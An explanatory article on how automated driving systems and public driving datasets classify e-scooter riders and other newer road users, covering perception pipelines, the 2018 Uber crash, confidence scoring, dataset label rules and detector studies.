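# E-scooters, delivery robots and one-wheels: road users that arrived after driving systems had learned their categories

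## How a driving system sorts what it sees

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to drive a vehicle in place of a human. It has to find the people and machines nearby and estimate where each will be a few seconds later. Most systems do this partly by assigning each object to one of a short list of classes, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The class affects the path the software predicts for the object and how much room the vehicle leaves around it. Engineers choose these classes before they train the software.

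Rental e-scooters, self-balancing boards, delivery robots and driverless cars appeared on public streets during the 2010s, after the first category lists were written. An e-scooter is a stand-up kick scooter with an electric motor. The term doesn't cover seated mopeds or the mobility scooters that disabled people use. An e-scooter rider is a vulnerable road user, a person in traffic without a vehicle body around them, like a pedestrian or a motorcyclist. A delivery robot is a small unmanned vehicle that carries goods along pavements and over crossings, usually with a human supervising from a distance. How a vehicle with a fixed list responds to one of these depends on how it sorts what it sees.

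### One cyclist, from laser return to steering wheel

Engineers have usually built driving software as a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the chain into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole chain for Delft University of Technology's converted Toyota Prius, which drives at low speed among pedestrians and cyclists.

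The Prius carries eight cameras and two lidars. A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. Many vehicles also have radar. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says that lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. At this stage the cyclist is a clump of points without a category.

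The category comes from a detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image or laser scan and gives it a class and a confidence score. The detector in the Prius is a neural network that was trained on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving scenes, and it can assign only classes from a predefined set. An older method runs alongside it, removing the ground from the point cloud, grouping the remaining points into clusters and fitting a box to each without classifying them. The software then matches the two sets of boxes. The cyclist appears in both sets and gets the detector's class. A wardrobe that has fallen off a van appears only as a cluster, and the software labels it an "unknown object".

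The class starts to matter at the tracking stage, where the Prius runs a separate filter for each class and another for unknown objects. The filter smooths the cyclist's position from scan to scan, estimates a velocity, and projects the motion four seconds ahead as a spread of likely positions. The planner uses these predictions to compute several manoeuvres in parallel (pass on the left, pass on the right, stay behind), with a cap on the probability of hitting anyone at each moment. It sends the best-scoring workable manoeuvre to the steering and brakes, and replans ten times a second.

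In the Prius, then, the class reaches the planner only through the predicted motion. Commercial systems can use the class in other ways too. Waymo (2020) told the public that its software predicts different movements for a vehicle than for a cyclist or pedestrian. It also said that its planner slows to let a cyclist merge, avoids passing aggressively and allows for a cyclist taking the whole lane. If the detector puts a person in the wrong class, the system makes the wrong forecast and may also drive inappropriately around them. Later modules have little information to correct the mistake because, as Kapse points out, a perception module typically passes on only a box and a class label.

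### A label that kept changing

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and reported how the software had classified her.

Uber's software had three named classes, vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, plus "other" for anything unknown. It could assign a goal to an object in a named class. For instance, an object classed as a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as standing still, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. It made things worse by discarding the record of where an object had been whenever the object changed class.

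| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
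| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and the software tracked an object at her position until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, the NTSB found, its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as an object that had just appeared, so it never identified that she was walking across the road.

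The label was one of several failures. The system held back emergency braking for one second by design, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The human operator, who was there to step in, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

Newer systems rely less on class labels alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings, long lists of numbers that can carry far more about an object than one word does. A model that handles both images and language contributes hints about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw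 sensor data directly into steering commands. Nobody has to write a class list for such a network, but it still learns from recorded driving, so it gets no training on machines missing from the recordings. Waymo rejects the pure version as not safe enough at its scale, though Axios notes that the company also has a long head start to protect. Waymo's own system still uses a list of classes, though it depends on it less. It produces explicit objects with attributes alongside the embeddings, partly so that separate software can check each planned path before the car follows it.

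### Who writes the list, and why it freezes

A label set is the fixed list of categories that annotators may assign to objects in a dataset and that a model learns to output. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how people apply one. Annotators at a contractor, Scale AI, labeled a thousand short scenes from Boston and Singapore at two frames per second. They gave each object one of 23 classes, a three-dimensional box with a position, size and heading, an identity number that stays the same from frame to frame, and attributes such as pose and activity. The nuScenes team then checked the class and size of every tracked object, watched videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in, and rechecked objects with unusual dimensions, among which construction vehicles were the most irregular.

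Checks like these catch annotators who depart from the list of classes, but they do little about gaps in the list itself. An annotator who sees a machine that no class describes has to choose the nearest class, leave the object out, or use a catch-all class if the list has one. A catch-all class, like Uber's "other", is for objects that don't fit any of the other classes.

Engineers have to settle the list of classes before training because the labels, the network and later modules all depend on it. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the annotator's label and adjusts the network towards the label. The network's last layer has one output per class, so engineers need to know the number of classes to build it. If they add a class halfway through labelling, the finished frames contain no examples labelled with it. Those frames may also show the new thing under an old label,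 which the network would then learn. The main nuScenes score averages results over all the classes, so researchers can't use it to compare models with different lists. Adding a class can also change later modules. The Delft Prius, for example, would need another tracking filter for each new class.

Engineers also decide in advance the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work, called its operational design domain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition the car industry generally uses, from the standards body SAE. The definition covers environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. What happens inside those limits can still change after training, a problem that engineers call distribution shift.

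### A choice without "none of these"

A closed-set classifier is a model that can only answer with categories on its label set, whatever its input. The arithmetic at its last step shows why. Say the label set has three classes, and for some object the network produces raw scores of 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.2 for cyclist and −1.0 for car. A function called softmax turns raw scores into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

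- pedestrian: e^2.0 ≈ 7.39, and 7.39 / 11.08 ≈ 0.67
- cyclist: e^1.2 ≈ 3.32, and 3.32 / 11.08 ≈ 0.30
- car: e^−1.0 ≈ 0.37, and 0.37 / 11.08 ≈ 0.03

The three results always add up to 1. If the object was a person on an e-scooter, none of that 1 can go to "something else", because "something else" has no score. All of it is split among the three classes on the list, and the system outputs "pedestrian, 0.67".

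The 0.67 means only that pedestrian scored highest of the three classes by a certain margin, not that the object has a two-thirds chance of being a pedestrian. If every raw score were 10 lower, the network would have found almost no evidence for any class, but softmax would still return 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03, because only the differences between scores count. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, explain that softmax assumes a fixed set of classes, so its values are not probabilities of being correct. Their example of a road user nobody foresaw is the e-scooter. Many detection datasets do not include it, and the researchers expect a model to generally class the rider as a pedestrian.

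Some detectors avoid the forced choice by scoring each class on its own. They put each raw score *s* through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s), which gives a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other classes. For an object with raw scores of −1.5 for pedestrian, −1.8 for cyclist and −4.5 for car, the separate confidences are about 0.18, 0.14 and 0.01. These low values better reflect that the object fits none of the classes well. But a detector also needs a cut-off below which it discards a box, because otherwise it would report many objects that aren't there. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would discard all three scores and report nothing. Softmax would have turned the same raw scores into 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03, and the detector would have reported a pedestrian.

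For the person on the scooter, being misclassified is usually less dangerous than being missed. A vehicle that classifies the rider as a pedestrian will predict walking pace for someone doing perhaps 15 miles per hour, which is dangerous, but it will still register a person to avoid. If the system drops the rider's box, it will treat that stretch of road as empty unless another component, such as the clustering step in the Delft car, detects something there. Lowering the cut-off would recover some of the missing riders but cause more false alarms, which Uber gave as the reason for holding back its brakes.

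Adding an "unknown" category helps only if the later steps handle the objects in it sensibly. The Delft car tracks unknown objects and predicts their motion as it does for other objects. Uber's software, by contrast, had an "other" class and predicted that anything in it would not move.

### When the newcomers arrived

KITTI, which Fong and colleagues call the first large driving dataset to combine several sensors with three-dimensional labels, came out in 2012. The road users described below all arrived later, although the machines had predecessors, such as the Autoped, a petrol-driven stand-up scooter produced from 1915 to 1922.

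- **2014.** The Onewheel goes on sale. It is a self-balancing electric board with a single wheel in the middle, and the CPSC, the US regulator for consumer products, dates its sales from that year. One-wheel has since become a common name for boards of this type.
- **Around 2016.** Companies begin trying out small delivery robots on pavements. These were scattered trials, and no single launch day marks the start.
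- **2016.** nuTonomy, the company that went on to collect nuScenes, runs a pilot of self-driving taxis in a district of Singapore.
- **September 2017.** Bird puts its first shared e-scooters on the street in Santa Monica, California. Bird (2018) says that it was the first company to offer shared e-scooters without docking stations, and the Santa Monica Daily Press also reported a September launch.
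- **November 2017.** Waymo has cars on public roads near Phoenix, Arizona, with no human test driver. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the number at about 100 minivans and called Waymo the first company to do this.
- **2018.** Shared e-scooters spread. By its first anniversary in September, Bird counted 100 cities. In August, City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Selects Bird, Jump, Lime and Lyft for Shared Mobility Pilot* (2018) had set the opening fleet of a city pilot at 2,000 e-scooters from four operators.
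- **8 October 2020.** Waymo (2020) opens its driverless taxis in Phoenix to members of its public service, with new customers to follow within weeks. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo (2026).

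## Where driving datasets put the e-scooter

An annotator following the written rules of seven public driving datasets would give an adult riding an e-scooter seven different labels, one for each dataset.

Two of the seven datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, predate shared e-scooters. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded KITTI from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and describe it in *Vision meets Robotics*. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines the classes for a collection of street images. nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset followed while the scooters were spreading. The self-driving company Argo AI then built Argoverse 2, whose classes appear in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*. *Mixed Signals* (2025) combines laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit. Rasch and Pai built *MicroVision* (2026)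 around pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders because existing datasets often leave e-scooters out or don't separate them from bicycles.

| Dataset | Recorded | Classes | Label for a person riding an e-scooter | Rider and device together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 26 September to 3 October 2011 | 8 | "Misc", going by its example of a Segway | not specified |
| Cityscapes | by 2016 | 30, of which 19 in the benchmark | "rider" | no |
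| nuScenes | six months in 2017–2018 | 23, reduced to 10 in the detection benchmark | "personal mobility", a type of pedestrian | yes |
| Waymo Open Dataset | by 2020 | 4 for boxes | "pedestrian" | yes |
| Argoverse 2 | by 2021 | 26 in the benchmark | "wheeled rider", on a "wheeled device" | no |
| Mixed Signals | by early 2024 | 10, reduced to 3 in the benchmark | "portable personal mobility vehicle" or "motorcycle", depending on the document | yes |
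| MicroVision | July 2024 to June 2025 | 5 | "e-scooterist" | yes |

A date after "by" is a publication date or, for Mixed Signals, the date of questions about the labelling, so the data was recorded earlier.

### Rules from before the scooters

KITTI's eight classes are car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and "Misc". Geiger and colleagues gave trailers and Segways as examples of Misc. A Segway is a battery-powered platform with two wheels side by side that the rider stands on. It was the closest thing to an e-scooter that a German annotator was likely to see in 2011, so annotators would probably have put an e-scooter in Misc too. A model can't learn much about motion from a class that contains both Segways and trailers. The team focused its labelling on cars and pedestrians.

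Cordts and colleagues wrote a more general rule for Cityscapes. Their annotators outlined objects instead of drawing boxes, and sorted people by how they would move. "Person" covers anyone who would mainly use their legs, including someone pushing a bicycle. "Rider" covers anyone relying on a device to move, and the examples include scooters, skateboards and Segways. The definition would have covered a person on an e-scooter even without those examples, so nobody had to revise it in 2018. The drawback is that "rider" also groups together people who move differently, such as horse riders, wheelchair users, inline skaters and the drivers of open-top cars.

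The scooter itself is harder to place in Cityscapes. Annotators label vehicles separately from their riders, and the "motorcycle" class includes "motorcycles, mopeds, and scooters". Next to mopeds, the word "scooter" most naturally means the seated kind. An annotator who took the word literally would put a stand-up e-scooter among the motorcycles, while one who didn't could use "dynamic", a leftover class that the benchmark ignores and that covers movable things such as bins and luggage. *CAR* (2021), which added finer attributes to Cityscapes, sorted small vehicles into bicycles, motorcycles, flat drivable surfaces and "other", with a scooter as its example of "other".

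### The 395 boxes in nuScenes

The full nuScenes dataset came out in March 2019 (Caesar 2020). Seven of its 23 classes are types of pedestrian: adult, child, construction worker, police officer, stroller, wheelchair and "personal mobility". Annotators are instructed to use personal mobility for small electric or self-propelled vehicles that people ride upright, such as skateboards, Segways and scooters, and to draw one box around the vehicle and its rider.

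Annotators of the nuScenes driving dataset rarely needed its personal mobility class. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 395 personal mobility boxes out of 1,166,187 (0.03%), compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians and 11,859 for bicycles. The 395 boxes represent far fewer than 395 people, because annotators labelled each person again in every frame. At two frames per second, someone in view for a whole 20-second scene would account for about 40 boxes, so all 395 could come from as few as ten people. Some of them were presumably on skateboards or Segways rather than e-scooters. The team recorded the data in 2017 and 2018, when shared e-scooters had only begun to spread.

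Researchers mostly use nuScenes through its benchmarks, which have shorter class lists. According to the supplement to *nuScenes*, the team cut 23 classes to ten for detection by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. For tracking, it also dropped three classes of mostly static objects. Personal mobility maps to "void" in both benchmarks, so a model gets no credit for finding these riders and no penalty for missing them. When a detector is trained on the ten benchmark classes, the riders appear in the training frames without a label, like a wall or a tree, and training pushes the network towards reporting nothing there.

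Rarity only partly explains why the team dropped personal mobility, the class that includes people on scooters. Police officers have 727 boxes and children 2,066, both far below the cut-off, but the team merged them into "pedestrian". It could have done the same with personal mobility, which was already a type of pedestrian in the full list. Instead it mapped the class to void, along with strollers and wheelchairs.

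There is a good case for leaving out such a small class. The nuScenes score averages across classes, so a class with 395 boxes would count as much as cars, with 493,322. The score could then rise or fall with how a model handled a few dozen people. Even bicycles, which just passed the cut-off, were hard to detect. The supplement reports average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, scored 68.4 on cars, 59.7 on pedestrians and 1.1 on bicycles. Much of the gap came from parked and half-hidden bicycles, and the bicycle score rose to 30 when the team counted only bicycles on roads and pavements.

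The omission still affects many researchers, since Fong and colleagues describe nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets. A researcher could follow standard practice, report a good score, and never learn how the model handles a person on an e-scooter.

### One word for several machines

Waymo's labelling rules, reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), are the first in the table to name electric kick scooters. People count as pedestrians if they are walking, or if they are riding kick scooters, "including electric kick scooters", Segways or skateboards. One label covers the person and the scooter. A person riding a bicycle is a cyclist, but a person pushing one is a pedestrian, and the pedestrian label leaves out the bicycle.

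Waymo's boxes have only four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign), so labelers had to put e-scooter riders in an existing class or leave them out. Waymo (2022) later added labels for individual laser points, with 23 classes. These include separate classes for bicyclists, motorcyclists, parked bicycles and parked motorcycles, but none for scooters.

Waymo's labelling rule clearly puts scooter riders in the pedestrian class, but this makes the class less useful for predicting speed. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles 4. A scooter rider doing 15 miles per hour covers 6.7 metres per second, about five times the pedestrian average. A model trained on Waymo's labels has to distinguish riders from walkers by other cues, such as measured speed.

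Annotators also don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* notes that Waymo's labels often break its own guidelines. The researchers had to assemble a subset of images with compliant labels before they could test whether a model could follow the written rules. The published rules are therefore a more reliable guide to what Waymo wanted than to how its annotators labelled any particular scooter rider.

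Other rule-writers used wording that leaves the e-scooter in doubt. In Argoverse 2, an annotator has to reach the answer by elimination:

- A *bicycle* has pedals and no motor.
- A *motorcycle* has an engine that the rider straddles.
- A *wheelchair* includes low-speed seated scooters that people don't use on the road, but an e-scooter rider stands.
- A *wheeled device* is anything else that helps to transport a person and fits no more specific class.

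That leaves "wheeled device". The examples in its definition include skateboards, non-motorized scooters, Segways and golf carts, but not powered e-scooters. The class is still better read as a catch-all that includes e-scooters, because Segways and golf carts have motors too and no other class fits. The word "non-motorized" could, however, be taken to exclude them. The class covers both a skateboard weighing a few kilograms and a golf cart. Argoverse also has a "wheeled rider" class, so the person and the scooter are separate objects, each with its own box.

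Scale AI, the contractor that labelled nuScenes, leaves a similar gap in one set of its own label definitions. Its "wheeled pedestrian" class covers people on non-motorized scooters, skateboards, roller skates and Segways, and excludes motor scooters. An e-scooter has a motor, but it isn't clearly a "motor scooter", which usually means a machine with a seat, so the annotator has to guess.

The published class definitions for Mixed Signals differ from the instructions given to its annotators, who worked for the labelling company Segments.ai. The definitions put electric scooters under "portable personal mobility vehicle", along with hoverboards and Segways, but the instructions list "scooters" under motorcycles. The documents also differ on mopeds, which are motorcycles in the definitions and portable vehicles in the instructions, and on electric bikes, which are bicycles in the definitions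 and motorcycles in the instructions. An annotator who followed the instructions would have labelled an e-scooter as a motorcycle, and a researcher relying on the definitions would look for it in the wrong class. The instructions also contain conflicting rules for unclear objects. One is to leave them unlabelled, and the other is to use an "unsure" category, which isn't one of the ten classes.

### A class of its own

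Rasch and Pai gave the e-scooter its own classes, based on what the rider is doing. They label three kinds of people (pedestrian, cyclist and e-scooterist) and two kinds of parked or riderless vehicle (bicycle and e-scooter). An e-scooterist is the vehicle and at least one person travelling on it, in a single box, even when the rider is waiting at a traffic light or just getting on. Once the person gets off and pushes, the annotator draws separate boxes for a pedestrian and an e-scooter. They distinguish ridden from parked scooters because a scooter with a rider may move off at any moment, while a parked one is an obstacle.

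The team recorded in Gothenburg for a year, with a camera on an e-scooter, on a bicycle and in a pedestrian's hand. This gave them views from pavements and cycle paths, where cars can't record. The dataset has 34,866 labelled objects in 8,706 images, including 5,091 e-scooterists and 4,772 cyclists. E-scooterists make up about 15% of the objects, compared with 0.03% for the whole personal mobility class in nuScenes. The team chose frames partly to balance the classes, so these figures don't show how common e-scooters are in Gothenburg.

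Rasch and Pai also measured how consistently people can apply the list. Three annotators independently labelled the same 258 images, and the researchers compared them in pairs. They matched boxes that overlapped by more than half and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of objects on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. If they agreed on 90% of objects and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

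| Class | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| E-scooterist | 0.938 |
| Cyclist | 0.922 |
| Pedestrian | 0.811 |
| Bicycle, no rider | 0.761 |
| E-scooter, no rider | 0.728 |
| All classes | 0.824 |

The annotators agreed more about e-scooter riders than about anything else on the list, and the detectors that Rasch and Pai trained also scored highest on that class. Parked vehicles were harder because they stand in dense clusters and hide one another. Kappa fell to 0.877 for e-scooterists who looked small in the image. The test was small and covered one city, mostly in daylight, but it shows that people can readily tell an e-scooter rider from a pedestrian or a cyclist when the label list has a category for it. Poor visibility is therefore an unlikely explanation for the seven labels in the first table.

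Rasch and Pai left mopeds and large delivery cycles out of MicroVision's categories because they were rare in the recordings, and they didn't include monowheels either. Like e-scooter riders in KITTI, people riding these vehicles have no class of their own, and MicroVision has no "Misc" class to put them in.

### Merging two datasets

Engineers often combine datasets to get more examples, which requires a single list of classes. py123d, a toolkit that converts many driving datasets to one format, keeps the original labels, so personal mobility is still a separate class in its version of nuScenes. For Waymo it has five types: vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist and unknown. A conversion function then maps a dataset's labels to a shared default set, as py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* documents. Whoever writes that function has to decide which shared class e-scooter riders belong in.

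An engineer might merge Waymo's data with nuScenes and keep three classes: vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. If the engineer follows the nuScenes benchmark and drops the personal mobility class, a person on an e-scooter is a pedestrian in the Waymo frames and unlabelled background in the nuScenes frames. The network then trains on contradictory examples of the same kind of road user.

The effect on its confidence follows from the way training works. Let *r* be the share of such riders with the label "pedestrian", and let *q* be the network's confidence that a rider like this is a pedestrian. A common training penalty, averaged over all the riders, is

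−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The first part penalizes low confidence where a rider is labelled "pedestrian", and the second penalizes high confidence where a rider has no label. The slope with respect to *q* is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = r, so training pulls the confidence towards r, the share of riders with labels. If a quarter of the riders had labels, the confidence would settle near 0.25. A detector with a cut-off of 0.3 would discard the box, even though a detector trained only on the labelled quarter might have found the rider easily.

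In practice the result would be less clear-cut, because the two datasets come from different sensors and cities, and a network may learn to report riders in scenes like Waymo's and ignore them in scenes like those in nuScenes. The 395 boxes in nuScenes are also too few to do much harm, but a larger dataset that left many riders unlabelled would do more.

The engineer could avoid the contradiction by mapping personal mobility to pedestrian, which matches Waymo's rule but loses the distinction. Adding MicroVision would then mean relabeling its 5,091 e-scooterists as pedestrians too. A software rule alone can't separate the scooter riders from Waymo's other pedestrians, because Waymo's boxes don't record which pedestrians were on scooters. A person or another model would have to check the images.

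Datasets can differ in how they draw boxes even where their classes can be matched. Waymo's annotators draw one box around the rider and scooter, while Argoverse's draw a separate box for each. An engineer can merge Argoverse's boxes by pairing each "wheeled rider" with the nearest "wheeled device", but this would also include people in golf carts unless the engineer filters them out by size. Splitting Waymo's boxes in two would mean relabelling.

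Testing a model on a dataset with different labeling rules also produces misleading scores. A model trained on Waymo's labels may draw one box around an e-scooter rider in Argoverse 2 and label it a pedestrian, which is correct under Waymo's rules. Argoverse 2 labels the rider and the scooter separately, as a wheeled rider and a wheeled device, so its scoring counts one false alarm and two misses even though the model found the person.

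### What companies use on the road

Cyclists have had organised help in getting their own object class. In December 2021, Ford Authority (2021) reported, Argo AI published six technical guidelines for how self-driving vehicles should behave around cyclists, developed with the League of American Bicyclists, a national advocacy group. The first is that cyclists should be a distinct object class because, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports, their behaviour distinguishes them from "scooter users or pedestrians". Developers should also label many kinds of bicycle, including recumbents, electric bikes and bikes with trailers. The other guidelines cover predicting how cyclists typically behave, mapping bike lanes and cycling laws, driving consistently, slowing down when uncertain, and testing continuously.

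The League of American Bicyclists' *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* (2023) have since gained wider support. The robotaxi company Cruise backs them, and Waymo announces in *Advocacy Meets Innovation* that it endorses the League's work on the subject. In *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims*, the advocacy group CalBike argues that regulators should write the principles into rules.

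The first guideline is based on the idea that cyclists, scooter users and pedestrians behave differently. That idea would also support a separate class for scooter users, but the guideline calls for one only for cyclists. A developer could follow it and still group scooter users with pedestrians, as Waymo's public dataset does, or with golf carts, as Argo AI's own dataset does.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that people on scooters and skateboards look like people on foot but can travel much faster and change direction suddenly, so the driving system has to tell the two apart and predict their speed and intentions. Waymo's cars met these riders 8 to 9 times more often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix than in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the company had built its core set of tests. Riders who came within 3 metres of the car at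 more than 5 metres per second were 17 times more common.

The Chandler tests covered riders who travelled along the road like vehicles or over crossings like pedestrians. They poorly covered riders who started on a crossing and then suddenly left it, and riders who went the wrong way along the road. A typical pedestrian or driver would do neither.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* requires Waymo's driving system to make a distinction that the company's public labels leave out. Engineers could meet this requirement with a separate class, an attribute attached to "pedestrian", or a prediction based on measured motion. Companies mostly don't publish the label sets their vehicles use, so outsiders usually can't check which method a company has chosen. Uber's list of classes became public only because the NTSB investigated a death.

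## What detectors do with an e-scooter rider

University researchers have published how many e-scooter riders a detector finds and what label it gives them, information that companies mostly keep private. The earliest experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used networks that are now several generations old. Their scores are out of date, but the experiments show step by step how a system can miss a rider.

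### A second network to look for the scooter

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) starts from YOLOv3, a free general-purpose detector trained on COCO, a public image collection, to recognize 80 classes of everyday objects. One class is "person", and YOLOv3 gave that label to e-scooter riders too.

The researchers didn't retrain YOLOv3. They put a second network behind it, in three steps:

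1. YOLOv3 draws a box around each person in the image.
2. The software makes the box three times as wide and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height, since a scooter would be beneath the person or beside them.
3. The enlarged patch goes to MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, which the researchers had retrained to output a number between 0 (not riding) and 1 (riding).

Most of the training pictures came from a car with six cameras on its roof, which recorded 83 encounters with e-scooter riders. The team trained the second network on about 19,000 patches, half of them showing riders, and tested it on 2,497 patches recorded on another day. It classified 91% of the test patches correctly. Of the patches it labelled as riders, 92% did show riders (its precision), and it recognised 90% of the patches that showed riders (its recall). Toyota's safety research centre paid for the work.

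Those figures apply only when YOLOv3 has already found the person. Apurv and colleagues also tested the two networks together on 276 full images containing 171 riders and 985 pedestrians. The system correctly identified 127 riders, a recall of 0.74. YOLOv3 found 82% of the riders and missed 31, many of whom were far away. The second network recognised 91% of the riders YOLOv3 found and labelled the other 13 as pedestrians.

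The chain missed riders more than twice as often as it mislabelled them. The scooter doesn't seem to have caused the misses, because YOLOv3 found only 63% of the pedestrians. However, more of the pedestrians than the riders may have been far away. All 276 images come from 12 encounters, so many must show the same rider again, which makes the effective sample smaller.

The second network had trouble with distant riders facing away from the camera, because the rider's body hides the scooter. A car coming up behind a scooter in the same lane has this view.

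### When something hides the rider

Apurv and colleagues tested few partly hidden riders. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) designed a test for such riders in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*. They collected 1,130 images from public sources, 543 of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians and cyclists, with 0 to 99% of the person hidden. To hide parts of the riders, they pasted obstacles over the pictures.

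The 2021 method did badly, getting only 0.439 of all its answers right (its accuracy). Answering "not an e-scooter rider" every time would score 0.519 on the same images, although that comparison is a little unfair because the method has to find each person before it can answer.

Gilroy and colleagues then replaced the YOLOv3 person detector with CenterNet and the MobileNetV2 classifier with a larger one, ResNet101. They also made the box depend on the person's shape. A whole standing person fills a tall, narrow box, so if the height is less than 2.5 times the width, something is probably covering the legs. The software then extends the box further down to where the scooter should be.

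Accuracy rose to 0.599, so the new method still got four in ten wrong. The paper's headline figure, a 15.93% improvement, is the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points. In relative terms, the new method gave about 36% more right answers. Most of the gain came from the new person detector and the new boxes together, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two. Replacing only the classifier in the 2021 method with ResNet101 raised accuracy to just 0.460.

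Accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden. Some older classifiers did better on heavily obscured riders. AlexNet, for instance, recognised a higher share of those more than 60% covered, but it also labelled 57 other people as e-scooter riders. Another classifier, SqueezeNet, did so 87 times. Gilroy and colleagues warn that this mistake is also dangerous, because a car that misclassifies a pedestrian as a fast vehicle may brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind.

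The obstacles were artificial, and a pasted-on obstacle may be easier or harder for a network than a real parked van. The result is still a useful check on the high scores in the early papers. Gilroy and colleagues mention another e-scooter detector, from 2021, with a reported accuracy above 0.9. Its developers trained it on 140 pictures from web searches and validated it on 60, none of which showed a partly hidden rider.

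### Detectors that have the class

The best current measurements come from MicroVision, the Gothenburg dataset in which e-scooter riders have their own class. Rasch and Pai used it in 2026 to train three detectors of different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then classifies them. YOLO11, a descendant of the detector in the 2021 experiment, does both in one pass. RF-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Rasch and Pai started with versions already trained on other images and trained each for another 100 rounds on MicroVision. They kept whole scenes together when they divided the data, so that no rider appeared in both the training and the test images.

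The score is average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Rasch and Pai averaged the score over ten minimum overlaps, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A detector that finds a rider but draws a loose box therefore scores lower.

| Class | Faster R-CNN | YOLO11 | RF-DETR | RF-DETR, small | RF-DETR, medium | RF-DETR, large |
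|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooterist | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.816 | 0.950 |
| Cyclist | 0.669 | 0.766 | 0.813 | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.932 |
| E-scooter, no rider | 0.510 | 0.692 | 0.702 | 0.226 | 0.583 | 0.879 |
| Pedestrian | 0.499 | 0.597 | 0.629 | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 |
| Bicycle, no rider | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.597 | 0.233 | 0.411 | 0.818 |
| Mean of classes | 0.580 | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.346 | 0.641 | 0.890 |

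RF-DETR's overall score is 0.726 in the results and 0.723 in the abstract. The five class scores average 0.726, so the abstract's figure is probably an error.

All three detectors scored much lower on pedestrians than on e-scooter riders, partly because so many of the pedestrians are tiny figures in the background. But RF-DETR also did better on riders than on pedestrians within each size group. So e-scooter riders are not especially hard for a network to recognise once it has been trained on several thousand examples labelled as their own class.

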